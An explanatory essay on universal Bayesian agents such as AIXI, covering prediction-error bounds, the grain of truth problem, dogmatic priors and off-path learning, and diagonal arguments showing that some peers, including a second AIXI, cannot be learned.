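# Can a universal Bayesian agent learn from agents that reason very differently?

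## The universal Bayesian agent and what it could learn from others

A universal Bayesian agent is an idealised learner that starts with no specific knowledge of its surroundings, gives some credence to every explanation a computer program can express, and chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward. The standard example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 by extending Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of sequence prediction. Nobody can run AIXI, since it needs unlimited computation. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, suggests reading it as an abstract description of strong AI that omits implementation details, rather than as a recipe for building one. AIXI is still useful as a limiting case, because its failures to learn cannot be due to a lack of computing power.

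AIXI may have to learn about other agents. A peer is any agent whose behaviour a learner observes, whether it is an ally, a rival or a teacher. How closely a peer's reasoning resembles AIXI's is a poor guide to what AIXI can learn about it. AIXI can in principle learn to predict a peer that reasons very differently, provided some program reproduces the peer's behaviour, but it cannot represent a copy of itself.

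### Histories, and a game of pennies

At each time step t, AIXI takes an action aₜ and its environment returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The record a₁e₁a₂e₂…aₜeₜ is called the history, and it is the agent's only evidence. In Leike's illustration, the agent is a robot whose actions are motor commands and data packets. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or a goal-checking module. A policy is a rule that takes a history and returns the next action, or a probability for each possible action. An environment is a rule that takes a history and an action and returns a probability for each possible percept.

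Matching pennies is about the smallest environment with a peer in it. Two players each put down a coin at the same moment, heads or tails up. The matcher wins if the coins agree and the mismatcher wins if they differ. With 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the matcher's payoff written first, the payoffs are:

| | Mismatcher plays heads | Mismatcher plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher plays heads | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
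| Matcher plays tails | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Each player can exploit any pattern in the other's choices. In a single round, the only equilibrium is for both players to flip fair coins, which earns each one half on average. If AIXI is the matcher and the game repeats forever, its action in each round is its own coin, and its percept is the other player's coin together with a reward of 1 or 0.

### The universal mixture

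AIXI does not know which environment it faces. It has a hypothesis class, which is a set of candidate environments ν with a positive prior weight w(ν) on each, and it predicts with their weighted sum, the universal mixture ξ:

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ), with w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

The double bar separates the percepts, which the environment produces, from the actions, which are its inputs. K(ν), the description length of ν, is the number of bits in the shortest program for ν on some fixed universal computer. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) gives a string of one million ones as an example with a short description; a random string has no description much shorter than itself. The same paper traces the weights to Occam's preference for simple explanations, which is why shorter programs get more weight, and to Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation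 that fits, which is why no program gets weight zero.

An equivalent way to build ξ is easier to picture. We run every possible program on the universal computer with the actions so far as input, keep the programs that print exactly the percepts so far, and add up 2^(−length) over those programs.

As percepts come in, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each ν by the probability ν gave to the percepts and divides by the probability ξ gave to them. Suppose, with made-up lengths, that "the mismatcher flips a fair coin" takes 5 bits to describe and "the mismatcher alternates heads and tails" takes 10. The alternation hypothesis then starts with 1/32 of the fair-coin hypothesis's weight. If the coins do alternate, the alternation hypothesis gives each one probability 1 and the fair-coin hypothesis gives it 1/2, so the odds in favor of alternation double every round. The two weights are equal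 after 5 rounds, and after 15 the odds are 1,024 to 1 for alternation. A pattern that took 100 bits to describe would need 95 rounds to reach the same weight as the fair-coin hypothesis. A hypothesis that starts with zero weight keeps zero weight however long the game lasts.

The agent then has to act. If step m is the last, AIXI chooses aₖ by working out

max over aₖ, Σ over eₖ, …, max over aₘ, Σ over eₘ of (rₖ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

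and taking an action that attains the outermost maximum. Maxima and sums alternate because the agent picks its own moves but has to average over the replies. (With no last step, a discount on later rewards keeps the total finite.) The look-ahead matters when a peer reacts. Against a mismatcher that always copies AIXI's previous coin, the winning plan is to play the same side for ever, and AIXI can find it because programs for such a copycat are in the mixture.

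### What the hypothesis class contains

The size of the class depends on what "a program can express" means, and there are three levels to keep apart.

A quantity is computable if a program can calculate it to any requested accuracy. For example, a coin's one-third chance of heads is computable, and so is the next move of an alternating player.

A quantity is lower semicomputable if a program can approximate it from below, even if there is no way to compute how close the approximation is. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) defines this using a computable function φ(x, k) that never decreases as k grows and converges to the quantity. The standard example is the probability that a universal computer halts when coin flips supply its program. This can be approximated by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−length) whenever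 one halts. The total rises towards the probability, but the remaining error is unknown because programs that are still running might halt later. AIXI's hypotheses are the environments whose probabilities are lower semicomputable.

A quantity is limit-computable if a program's guesses converge to it, even if they rise and fall along the way and there is no bound on how long they take. One example is the kind of prediction AIXI makes, the probability of the next symbol given the past. This probability is a ratio of two numbers that a program can approximate only from below, and as both estimates rise, their ratio can rise or fall. Leike shows that the next-symbol probabilities of Solomonoff's predictor, the passive predecessor of ξ, are limit-computable but do not belong to any lower level of computability.

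Sources disagree about how hard AIXI's own choices are to compute. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* calls them limit-computable. Leike argues that they are not, because two actions can have exactly equal value and detecting such a tie is hard. An agent that accepts slightly less than the best action is limit-computable. But the lower bound in Leike's thesis shows only that exact AIXI is not computable, and Wyeth and Hutter write that AIXI may be one level above the limit-computable. All of these sources treat AIXI as harder to compute than the environments it considers, which is why AIXI is not in its own class of environments.

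At the lower semicomputable level, the class includes semimeasures, which are probability assignments that may sum to less than one. It includes them because some programs print a few symbols and then run forever without printing any more, and no algorithm can exclude all such programs in advance. For example, if a program prints heads with probability 1/2, tails with probability 1/4, and otherwise nothing, its probabilities sum to 3/4. The remaining 1/4 is the probability that the output stops.

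In return, AIXI's mixture ξ dominates every environment μ in its class, meaning that for each μ there is a constant c > 0 such that ξ gives every history at least c times the probability that μ gives it. We can take c = w(μ) = 2^(−K(μ)), because ξ is a sum of non-negative terms and one of them is w(μ) · μ. If μ takes 20 bits to describe, ξ gives every history at least about a millionth of the probability that μ gives it, however long the history is. A learner that believed only in fair coins would not dominate a player who always shows heads. After t rounds, the learner would give the observed history probability 2^(−t) while the player's true probability is 1, and 2^(−t) eventually drops below any fixed fraction. Convergence theorems and error bounds for AIXI depend on the constant c.

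Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth. In games, it means that a player puts positive prior weight on what its peers actually do. A single learner facing a fixed program meets this condition easily. Meeting it becomes hard when the peers are also Bayesian learners, because each learner's class must then include the others' best responses to their own beliefs. Finding a rich class with that property is the grain of truth problem.

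### Peers as part of the environment

These definitions have no separate term for other agents, which AIXI treats as part of a single environment containing everything outside itself. In matching pennies, that environment is the rules of the game and the mismatcher's policy, combined into one function from AIXI's coins to AIXI's percepts. AIXI "models" the mismatcher if it gives weight to programs that reproduce the mismatcher's effect on those percepts.

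AIXI has no built-in variable for what a peer believes or wants. The shortest program for a clever opponent may well contain parts that function as beliefs and goals, and if it does, AIXI benefits from them without labelling them. If one program simulates a deliberating player and another reads the same moves from a table, AIXI distinguishes them only by length. AIXI can represent a peer when its hypothesis class includes the whole environment containing that peer.

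AIXI is not part of the environment that its hypotheses describe. Wyeth and Hutter compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not suppose that the game is computing him. Nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite AIXI's policy, and every hypothesis treats AIXI's actions, which are written after the double bar, as inputs that need no explanation.

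### What "learning from" a peer can mean

An agent can predict a peer. For AIXI, this means learning the right probabilities for the peer's effect on AIXI's percepts, even if it can't guess every move. For example, AIXI can perfectly represent a mismatcher who flips a fair coin. It learns that the chance of heads is one half and continues to win half the rounds.

Good predictions do not guarantee good play either. ξ depends on which universal computer measures the description lengths, and Leike constructs a perverse one that makes ξ put most of its weight on environments where any departure from a given policy leads to zero reward forever. AIXI then follows that policy as long as it keeps yielding some reward. If the task is to guess bits and the policy gets only every third one right, AIXI does worse than a random guesser, even though its estimate of its own policy's reward becomes accurate.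 Matching pennies against a player with a fixed sequence is one such task.

Using what a peer knows is different from predicting the peer. Suppose a neighbour announces tomorrow's weather every evening. AIXI benefits if it gives weight to programs in which the announcements correlate with the weather, and it doesn't need to know how the neighbour makes the forecasts. A recording that repeats "rain" every evening is completely predictable but useless as a forecast. If the neighbour has a private satellite feed, AIXI may be unable to predict the announcement, which is exactly why it gains from hearing it.

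An agent could also learn about dangers to itself by watching others. Leike observes that a robot that drives off a cliff may be too damaged to learn from the mistake, and that the reinforcement learning algorithms of his time learned about bad states only by visiting them. A robot that watched another of the same make drive off the cliff could learn the lesson without being damaged, provided it inferred that the same action would have the same result for it. AIXI can draw this inference only in terms of its percepts. Its class includes programs in which the camera goes dark and the rewards stop after the action "drive forward", and watching the other robot can raise the weight of such a program. No program in the class describes damage to AIXI's own policy, because the policy is not part of the environment.

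### Two kinds of unlike

People usually call another mind alien when it would take a lot of explaining. Description length makes this precise: a peer is more unlike the learner the more bits it takes to describe the peer given a description of the learner. AIXI's prior, however, measures description length relative to its universal computer, not to AIXI itself. Switching to a different universal computer changes every description length by at most a constant, roughly the size of a translator between the two. A computable alien that thinks in an unfamiliar formalism therefore adds a fixed number of bits to the description, and AIXI needs more data to make up for them. Suppose the mismatcher takes its moves from a good cryptographic generator with a secret 300-bit key. The moves would look like coin flips to any human opponent. But AIXI has no limit on computation, so it can treat the generator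 with its key as one more program a few hundred bits long, which should outweigh the fair-coin hypothesis after a few hundred rounds.

A peer can also be missing from the class entirely, even if it is easy to describe. For example, one English sentence is enough to specify a mismatcher who plays heads in round n if the nth computer program eventually halts and tails if it runs forever. But as Wyeth and Hutter note, a deterministic lower semicomputable environment must also be computable. No program computes these moves, so the class does not contain this player. A second AIXI is a starker example, because describing it takes no extra bits given the first, yet it is also missing from the class.

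How much this matters outside mathematics is debatable. Leike considers it a weak assumption that the true environment is computable, because current physical theories are computable and he knows of no evidence that the universe is not. If he is right, a learner will never meet the halting player. But a learner may be unable to represent even an ordinary peer, because representability depends on the learner's class of environments as much as on the peer. Much of reinforcement learning assumes that the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action. Leike points out that learning agents break this assumption, since what they do depends on their whole history. A learner that considers only environments satisfying the assumption can therefore have no hypothesis that fits a peer of its own design, even one running on ordinary hardware.

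## Theorems on learning a peer that the agent can represent

When a peer and its surroundings belong to AIXI's hypothesis class, AIXI's predictions about them converge to the true probabilities. Their total error is also bounded, and the bound depends only on the description length of the true environment. Solomonoff proved this for passive prediction in 1978. Hutter later extended it to an agent that acts, but the guarantee covers only the history that the agent's own actions produce.

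### The bound on prediction error

Let μ be the true environment, with the peer in it. At each step, take the difference between the probability that ξ gives to each possible next percept and the probability that μ gives to it, square these differences and add them up. This is the squared error of the step. The Solomonoff–Hutter bound limits its expected total over an endless history:

Σ over t of E[squared error at step t] ≤ K(μ) ln 2

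Here E averages over the histories that μ produces. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the bound with an added constant, which accounts for the fixed factor by which Solomonoff's original predictor may differ from a mixture with weights of exactly 2^(−K).

The proof needs little beyond dominance, and *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives it in compressed form:

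1. By dominance, ξ gives every history at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives it. The logarithm of the ratio μ/ξ is therefore at most K(μ) ln 2 for every history, however long.
2. Average this logarithm over the histories of length n that μ produces. The average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability assignment is from another, and it is also at most K(μ) ln 2.
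3. The probability of a history is a product of one-step probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. The divergence over n steps is the sum of the expected one-step divergences.
4. For any two probability assignments, the sum of squared differences is at most the divergence. The expected squared errors therefore add up to at most K(μ) ln 2 for every n, and so for the infinite sum as well.

AIXI's choice of actions doesn't affect this argument, because the probability of its actions appears in both the numerator and denominator of μ/ξ and cancels. The squared error goes to zero with probability 1, because an infinite sum of non-negative terms can be finite only if the terms shrink to zero. *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* proves convergence for any finite set of symbols, and for other classes and weights besides 2^(−K). The bound is then ln(1/w(μ)),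 so a learner with a much smaller class gets the same kind of guarantee for the environments in that class.

### What strangeness costs

Suppose 1,000 bits are enough to describe the peer and the world around it. The total squared error is then at most 693. Each step with a squared error above 0.01 adds more than 0.01 to that total, so the expected number of such steps is at most about 69,300 over the whole infinite history. (In matching pennies, a squared error of 0.01 means that AIXI's probability for heads is off by about 7 percentage points.) If the description takes 10,000 bits, both limits are ten times as large.

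An alien formalism that takes 200 bits to translate adds at most 139 to the total squared error, so the agent needs more data to learn from a peer that uses it, but it can still learn.

The error bound can still be very large. A peer whose moves depend on a gigabyte of stored experience might take 8 billion bits to describe, and the bound would then allow about 550 billion steps with a squared error above 0.01. At one step per second, that is more than 17,000 years. This is only an upper limit, and AIXI may do far better, for example if most of the stored experience never affects a move that AIXI sees. But the theorem alone doesn't guarantee much for a learner with a human lifetime of data.

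If neither the peer nor its world involves chance, a predictor that always guesses the symbol to which ξ assigns the highest probability makes at most K(μ) wrong guesses, as Leike shows. When the predictor guesses wrong, ξ gave the actual symbol a probability of at most 1/2, while μ gave it 1. Each wrong guess therefore at least halves the ratio of ξ's probability for the history to μ's, and dominance keeps this ratio from falling below 2^(−K(μ)). If the mismatcher with the secret 300-bit key takes 500 bits to describe in full, the predictor will guess wrong at most 500 times.

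A peer that acts partly at random is harder to score, because even a predictor that knows μ will make mistakes. Suppose μ takes 1,000 bits, and the peer in it follows a fixed rule but does the opposite 30% of the time. The informed predictor makes about 300,000 wrong guesses in a million rounds. How many more does ξ make? Solomonoff's theorem did not settle this satisfactorily, according to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, whose central result is a limit on the difference between the two error counts. In the version that Leike gives, the expected number of extra errors is at most

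K(μ) ln 4 + √(2 · N · K(μ) ln 16)

where N is the informed predictor's expected number of errors. That allows about 42,000 extra errors in the first million rounds, and the allowance keeps growing. But Leike also proves that the true figure is usually much lower. If there are two possible symbols and the true probabilities always stay at least ε away from 1/2, the expected number of extra errors never exceeds K(μ) ln 2 / ε. Here ε is 0.2, so the limit is under 3,500 however long the game lasts. The larger allowance matters only for peers whose moves are close to coin flips, and against such a peer a worse guess costs very little.

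None of these limits determines when the errors happen. Suppose a peer has alternated heads and tails for 999,999 rounds. The program "alternate until round 1,000,000, then play only heads" is only slightly longer than "alternate", because a million has a short description. If the extra instruction takes 15 bits, ξ still gives a switch odds of about 1 to 33,000. The earlier rounds don't lower these odds, since both programs predicted all of them. Leike notes that for this kind of reason ξ's confidence in a perfectly regular sequence approaches certainty more slowly than any computable function. If the peer does switch at round 1,000,000, the bound still holds, but AIXI makes its big mistake late.

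### Beliefs about the whole future

AIXI plans many steps ahead, so it needs good predictions beyond the next percept. In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem on the "merging of opinions" that covers the entire future. It requires absolute continuity, meaning that any event to which the learner gives probability zero also has a true probability of zero. In Leike's statement of the theorem, if a learner meets this condition, then with probability 1 the largest gap, across all events, between its probability and the true probability given the history so far shrinks to zero.

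The events include some that no finite history can settle, such as "the mismatcher will never play tails again". If that is true, AIXI gives it a probability close to 1 after finitely many rounds.

Dominance implies absolute continuity, so the theorem applies to AIXI in every environment that it can represent and that keeps producing percepts. Absolute continuity is slightly weaker than dominance, as an example adapted from Leike to a game of pennies shows. A learner is certain that the mismatcher flips a fair coin, but the mismatcher actually shows heads with probability 2/3 in each round until its first tails, and flips a fair coin only after that. During an opening run of heads, the ratio of the learner's probability for the history to the true probability shrinks by a factor of 3/4 per round. It eventually falls below any fixed fraction c, so the learner does not dominate the truth. Absolute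 continuity still holds, because with probability 1 a tails eventually turns up, and from then on the learner is exactly right. The condition can't be weakened much further, since Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1994 that a learner whose opinions merge with the truth in this strong sense must satisfy it, provided the learner never gives probability zero to a finite history that could occur.

Unlike the bound on squared error, Blackwell and Dubins's theorem gives no rate of convergence, but it does guarantee that AIXI's estimate of the value of the policy it is following becomes correct in the limit. A policy's value is its expected discounted reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, AIXI's estimate can't be off by more than the largest gap between ξ's and μ's probabilities, and this gap closes as AIXI follows the policy.

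### When the peer is learning too

In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied repeated games in which all the players are Bayesian learners. Each player knows the rules and payoffs, has beliefs about the others' strategies, and plays to maximise its own expected discounted payoff. If each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth about what the others actually do, the players learn to predict one another and their play converges to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing its strategy alone. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) recount this convergence result in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*.

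The argument rests on merging, which means that each player's forecast of the others becomes nearly right along the path of play. Since each player chooses a best response to its forecast, it ends up choosing nearly the best response to what the others really do. No player has to assume at the outset that the others play an equilibrium.

Wyeth and colleagues retell Kalai and Lehrer's example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. With illustrative payoffs, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. The strategies are grim triggers. The strategy gₜ cooperates until round t and then defects, but if anyone defects earlier, it defects forever from then on. The strategy g_∞ never defects first.

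This class contains the best response to any beliefs about which of its strategies the opponent is using. After a defection, every strategy in the class defects forever, so a player with such beliefs is certain that the opponent will keep defecting and does best to do the same. Before any defection, the player only has to decide when, if ever, to defect first, and each option is one of the gₜ.

Suppose that payoffs lose 10% of their value with each round of delay, and that both players believe the other is either g₁₀ or g_∞. In round 9, a player can defect and collect 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 14. If it cooperates instead, it can expect 30 from g_∞ but only 11.1 from g₁₀. Cooperating is better if the player gives g_∞ a probability above about 15%.

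If both players give g_∞ a weight of 50%, both cooperate, and once round 10 passes without a defection, each becomes certain, correctly, that the other will go on cooperating. If both give g_∞ only 10%, both defect in round 9. Neither had put any weight on g₉, so each sees something they thought was impossible, and their beliefs had no grain of truth. Spreading a little weight over all the other gₜ fixes this without changing either player's choice. Both still defect in round 9, and then correctly predict that the other will defect forever. This is also an equilibrium, but each player gets 1 per round when they could have had 3.

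This class is also very narrow. Wyeth and colleagues point out that it works for a single game that the players already know, and later impossibility results by Nachbar and by Foster and Young show how hard it is to find a richer class.

### Actions that the agent never tries

When two players cooperate forever, each may do so because it expects the other to punish a defection, but since neither defects, neither learns whether the other would punish it.

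Let AIXI play the same prisoner's dilemma against a peer that would in fact cooperate whatever AIXI did. As long as AIXI cooperates, the hypotheses "grim trigger" and "always cooperates" give the same probability to every percept, and Bayes' rule multiplies their weights by the same factor. If AIXI starts with odds of 4 to 1 on the grim trigger, the odds are still 4 to 1 after a million rounds. At those odds, defecting is worth 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 50 = 21.2 to AIXI and cooperating is worth 30, so AIXI cooperates. It predicts every move of the peer correctly and never discovers that it could have had 5 per round. (Whether it ought to take the 5 is another matter.)

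This doesn't contradict any of the theorems, because they count errors only on percepts that occur. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) write that AIXI learns the value of its own actions, but in general not the value of actions it doesn't take. The first is on-path learning and the second is off-path learning. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem has the same gap. The players' behaviour comes to match an equilibrium, but they may keep to it because of false beliefs about what would happen after a deviation.

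More data of the same kind doesn't close the gap. An agent is asymptotically optimal if the value of its policy converges to the value of the best policy in the true environment. Laurent Orseau proved in papers from 2010 and 2013 that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in some computable environments. Leike traces the failure to the early steps, when the agent knows little and has to rely on its prior. If the prior leads the agent to expect that an experiment would lose too much reward, the agent doesn't run it and never gets the evidence that would have corrected the prior.

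Experimenting only at the start does not solve the problem in general either. Leike considers a family of environments in which a path to a better state opens only at step k, and walking it takes about as long as the agent's planning horizon. If an agent tries the path only finitely many times, then in some environment in the family the path opens after the agent's last attempt. A peer could create the same problem by turning down every offer until a certain date.

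### The dogmatic prior

The perverse universal computer mentioned earlier shows how badly this can go. Leike and Hutter build such a mixture from any computable policy π, a small number ε and a trap environment ν, which matches ξ while the agent follows π and gives reward 0 for ever after a departure. Now let the agent predict and plan with

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

Every environment in the class still has positive weight in ξ′, so ξ′ is still a universal mixture and the prediction theorems hold for it. While the agent follows π, the trap ν and the original ξ assign the same probability to everything it sees, so their weights stay in the ratio 1 to ε and the trap's share stays at 1/(1+ε). A departure from π yields no reward if the trap is real and at most 1 if it isn't, so its expected value is at most ε/(1+ε), which is less than ε. The agent therefore follows π for as long as it expects more than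 ε from doing so. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior, because π can be any dogma.

Suppose AIXI sits at a desk and earns a reward of 0.3 per step. Across the room, a peer pulls a lever at every step and wins a prize nine times out of ten. AIXI can reach an identical lever, which would give AIXI a reward of 1 equally often. AIXI can see the peer, the peer's lever and the prizes. However, AIXI has a dogmatic prior in which π is "stay at the desk and never touch the lever" and ε is 0.1.

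AIXI easily learns about the peer. It observes every pull and prize, so the probability it assigns to a win on the next pull tends to 90%. The dogmatic prior hardly slows this down, because on this history ξ′ is 0.55 times ξ, which raises the upper bound on the total squared error by about 0.6.

Watching the peer does teach AIXI something about its own lever, because programs in which such levers reward whoever pulls them gain weight within ξ. Suppose, generously, that pulling comes to be worth the full 0.9 under ξ alone. The trap predicted the same prizes for the peer, so it still has a share of 1/1.1, or about 91%. Pulling is therefore worth about 0.09 × 0.9 ≈ 0.08, while staying at the desk is worth 0.3. AIXI predicts the peer perfectly but never pulls the lever, so it forgoes 0.6 per step forever. If staying at the desk were worth only 0.05, AIXI would pull the lever, because 0.08 is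 more than 0.05.

One could fairly object that nobody would choose this prior, and Leike and Hutter themselves describe such priors as unlucky or adversarial. Under a more ordinary prior, a single rule for both levers would probably be shorter than a rule with a trap for AIXI. If the trap took 30 extra bits, its odds would be about one in a billion, and AIXI would pull the lever at once.

This reply needs a principled way to say which universal computers are ordinary, and nobody has found one. The choice of computer hardly matters for prediction, because switching computers changes the number of errors by at most a constant, but Leike and Hutter conclude that no theorem of this kind can hold for AIXI's behaviour.

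The harm shrinks with the weight on the trap. Suppose AIXI gives probability q to its lever being a trap and is otherwise sure that pulling is worth 0.9. It then values pulling at 0.9(1 − q) and refuses only if the desk's reward is higher than that. Refusing therefore loses it less than 0.9q per step, which is 0.009 when q is 1%. Most people would call that reasonable caution, but even a loss this small, if permanent, means the agent is not asymptotically optimal.

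Some agents avoid the problem by exploring deliberately. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp (2013) acts like AIXI until the expected information from the best available experiment exceeds a threshold, then spends a whole planning horizon gathering information. The threshold falls towards zero, so no useful experiment is put off for ever. In the lever case, AIXI's uncertainty about whether the trap is real is about 0.44 bits, and pulling the lever would largely resolve it, so BayesExp would pull the lever once its threshold had fallen far enough. According to Leike, BayesExp is asymptotically optimal, and so is an agent that uses Thompson sampling, which acts for a while as if one randomly drawn hypothesis were true.

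But some traps are real, and Leike points out that because of them, no agent can guarantee in every environment that its average reward will catch up with that of the best policy in hindsight. Asymptotic optimality doesn't protect an agent from traps, because it compares the agent only with the best it could still do from its present position. Once BayesExp has pulled a lever that ends all reward, no policy can earn any more, so BayesExp counts as optimal.

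## Proofs that some agents cannot be learned

The guarantees so far assume that the learner's class contains the peer and its surroundings. Diagonalisation produces peers for which this assumption fails. It takes a list and builds a new item that differs from every listed item in at least one place, so the new item cannot be on the list.

### Putnam's opponent

In 1963, Hilary Putnam used diagonalisation to argue against Rudolf Carnap's programme of turning inductive reasoning into a formal logic. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, reduces Putnam's argument to two demands that no predictor can meet together: that it eventually pick up every computable pattern, and that it be computable itself.

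To see why, let the matcher in matching pennies rely on a computable predictor, and give the mismatcher a copy of the predictor's program. Before each round the mismatcher runs the program on the coins so far and plays the side with the lower probability, or heads if the two are equal. With invented probabilities, five rounds might go like this:

| Round | Predicted probability of heads | Mismatcher plays | Predicted probability of that side | Loss in bits |
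|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | heads | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.60 | tails | 0.40 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 0.30 | heads | 0.30 | 1.74 |
| 4 | 0.55 | tails | 0.45 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 0.80 | tails | 0.20 | 2.32 |

The loss is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to the coin that appeared. The predictor has detected the alternating pattern by round 5, when the coins stop alternating.

The mismatcher's side never has a predicted probability above one half, so the loss is at least one bit in every round. Here the total is 7.5 bits, while a predictor that always answered "one half" would have lost 5. After t rounds the predictor has given the coins a probability of at most 2^(−t). But the mismatcher's moves are computable, since they come from the predictor's program plus one comparison, so there is a computable hypothesis that gives them probability 1. (Strictly speaking, the mismatcher may only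 be able to approximate the predicted probabilities. Near a tie it might pick a side with probability 0.501, and the loss would then be 0.997 bits instead of 1.)

The argument assumes only that the predictor is computable. It rules out successful prediction, but the matcher can still play reasonably by ignoring its predictor and flipping a fair coin. It will then win half the rounds, because the mismatcher can't foresee the flips. Such an opponent also needs the learner's exact program and enough computing power to run it, and the argument gives no reason to think that a learner will often meet one.

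### An opponent that can evaluate ξ

ξ escapes Putnam's opponent because no program can compute ξ's predictions. A computable opponent can at best run an approximation of ξ, and then it is just another program in AIXI's class. Suppose the approximation takes 400 bits to describe and the instruction to play the less likely side takes 20. By the bound for environments without chance, a predictor that follows ξ makes at most 420 wrong guesses against this opponent.

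Sterkenburg presents the use of lower semicomputable hypotheses as an attempt to avoid diagonalisation, and explains it by analogy with functions on whole numbers. Suppose a program could list all the computable functions f₁, f₂, f₃, … that return a value for every input. Then g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would also be computable and return a value for every input, but it would differ from every function on the list, so no program can produce that list. But a program can list all computable functions if the list includes those that run forever on some inputs. The program for g is then on the list, and it runs forever when given its own number as input, so there is no contradiction. Lower semicomputable semimeasures are the probabilistic counterpart of these functions, and this is how their class can contain a mixture that dominates every member.

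An agent needs ξ's next-step probabilities, but no program can approximate them from below. Leike and Hutter proved this first, and Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof. If such a program existed, a mismatcher could use it to search for a number of heads in a row after which ξ's probability of another heads is above one half. The search must succeed, because ξ learns every computable sequence, including "heads forever". The mismatcher plays that many heads, then one tails, and then searches for the length of its next run. Its moves are computable, so ξ should learn to predict them. But ξ gives each of those tails a probability below one half, so the program cannot exist.

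A mismatcher that can evaluate ξ can defeat it the way Putnam's opponent defeats a computable predictor. It plays the side to which ξ gives the lower probability, so ξ loses at least one bit per round forever. No hypothesis in the class describes this player exactly, because if one did, dominance would limit ξ's total loss to that hypothesis's length in bits. The mismatcher's moves are limit-computable, which puts them just beyond AIXI's hypotheses. A class of limit-computable predictors would not solve the problem. Sterkenburg points out that Putnam's argument works again at that level, for an opponent that can find out which programs halt, and that the two diagonal arguments together cover every higher level.

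If the universe is computable, as Leike assumes, nobody will ever meet this mismatcher or AIXI. But anyone who imagines a machine running AIXI is already imagining a machine that can evaluate ξ, so it would be odd to rule out a second one.

### Two AIXIs

Suppose two AIXIs play matching pennies forever. For simplicity, each looks only one round ahead and breaks ties by a fixed rule, so neither acts at random.

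The matcher plays the side that it thinks the mismatcher is more likely to play. The mismatcher plays the opposite of the side that it thinks the matcher is more likely to play. If the coins differ, the matcher has lost, and the mismatcher's coin was the one that the matcher thought less likely. If the coins agree, the mismatcher has lost, and the matcher's coin was the one that the mismatcher thought less likely. Either way, the loser had given the other's coin a probability of at most one half. (In a tie, the probability is exactly one half.)

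The two AIXIs therefore have a combined loss of at least one bit per round, so the total loss of at least one of them grows without limit. If each had a hypothesis that described the other exactly, dominance would bound both total losses. So at least one AIXI is missing from the other's class.

Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI is not computable, so no program in its class can reproduce a second AIXI's response to every possible history. Two AIXIs therefore cannot represent each other, and the convergence theorems do not apply to either.

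Each AIXI may still predict the other correctly. Suppose the game instead rewards both players when their coins match, and both AIXIs settle on heads. Their play from then on is a computable sequence, which ξ can learn. Matching pennies is much harder because every round has a loser, and a player that plans only for the current round loses only when it mispredicts the other's coin.

### Learners with limited resources

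The same gap appears when both the learner and its hypotheses must run on a real computer. Suppose a learner considers every program of up to 20 bits and allows each one 1,000 steps per move. It has about two million programs to run, which can take two billion steps per move. A copy of this learner would need far more than 1,000 steps per move, so none of the learner's hypotheses can simulate the copy.

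Better programming can narrow this gap but can't close it. Suppose a learner needed only 900 steps per move to predict every opponent that uses up to 1,000. Putnam's opponent could then run the learner and use the remaining 100 steps to pick the side the learner considers less likely. This opponent would stay within the 1,000-step limit, but the learner would fail to predict it, which contradicts the assumption.

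Memory causes the same problem. The encyclopedia article *Belief Learning* considers players who each believe that the other's strategy depends only on the last k rounds. To play well given that belief, a player must remember more than k rounds. If k is 1, for example, the player needs a running count of what the opponent did after each possible outcome, and those counts depend on the entire game. So each player ends up with a strategy that the other considers impossible.

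In the working version of *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Nachbar (2003) relates this to an observation A. P. Dawid made in 1985. If a Bayesian's hypotheses satisfy a fairly mild diversity condition, its own prediction rule is, loosely speaking, more complicated than any process the Bayesian considers possible.

A class of strategies that contains every best response can lose this property when it gains one simple strategy. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*. The class of grim triggers has the property, but loses it if the class also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

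An example with the payoffs used earlier, and the same 10% loss of value per round, shows how. After eight rounds of mutual cooperation, a player thinks that the opponent is equally likely to be tit-for-tat or g₁₀, the trigger that defects from round 10. The best plan is as follows:

1. Defect in round 9, when either opponent would still cooperate.
2. Cooperate in round 10, although either opponent will now defect.
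3. Defect in round 11 and watch the opponent's move. Tit-for-tat cooperates in that round and g₁₀ does not.
4. Go back to cooperating if the opponent is tit-for-tat, and otherwise defect forever.

The plan is worth about 20.9, while the best strategy in the class is worth about 20.6. No grim trigger cooperates after a defection, and tit-for-tat never defects first, so the plan is not in the class. Given its beliefs, the player therefore chooses a strategy that a similar player would not have considered. We could add this plan to the class as well, but then players would need best responses to beliefs that include it. Leike and colleagues consider this typical and remark that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment.

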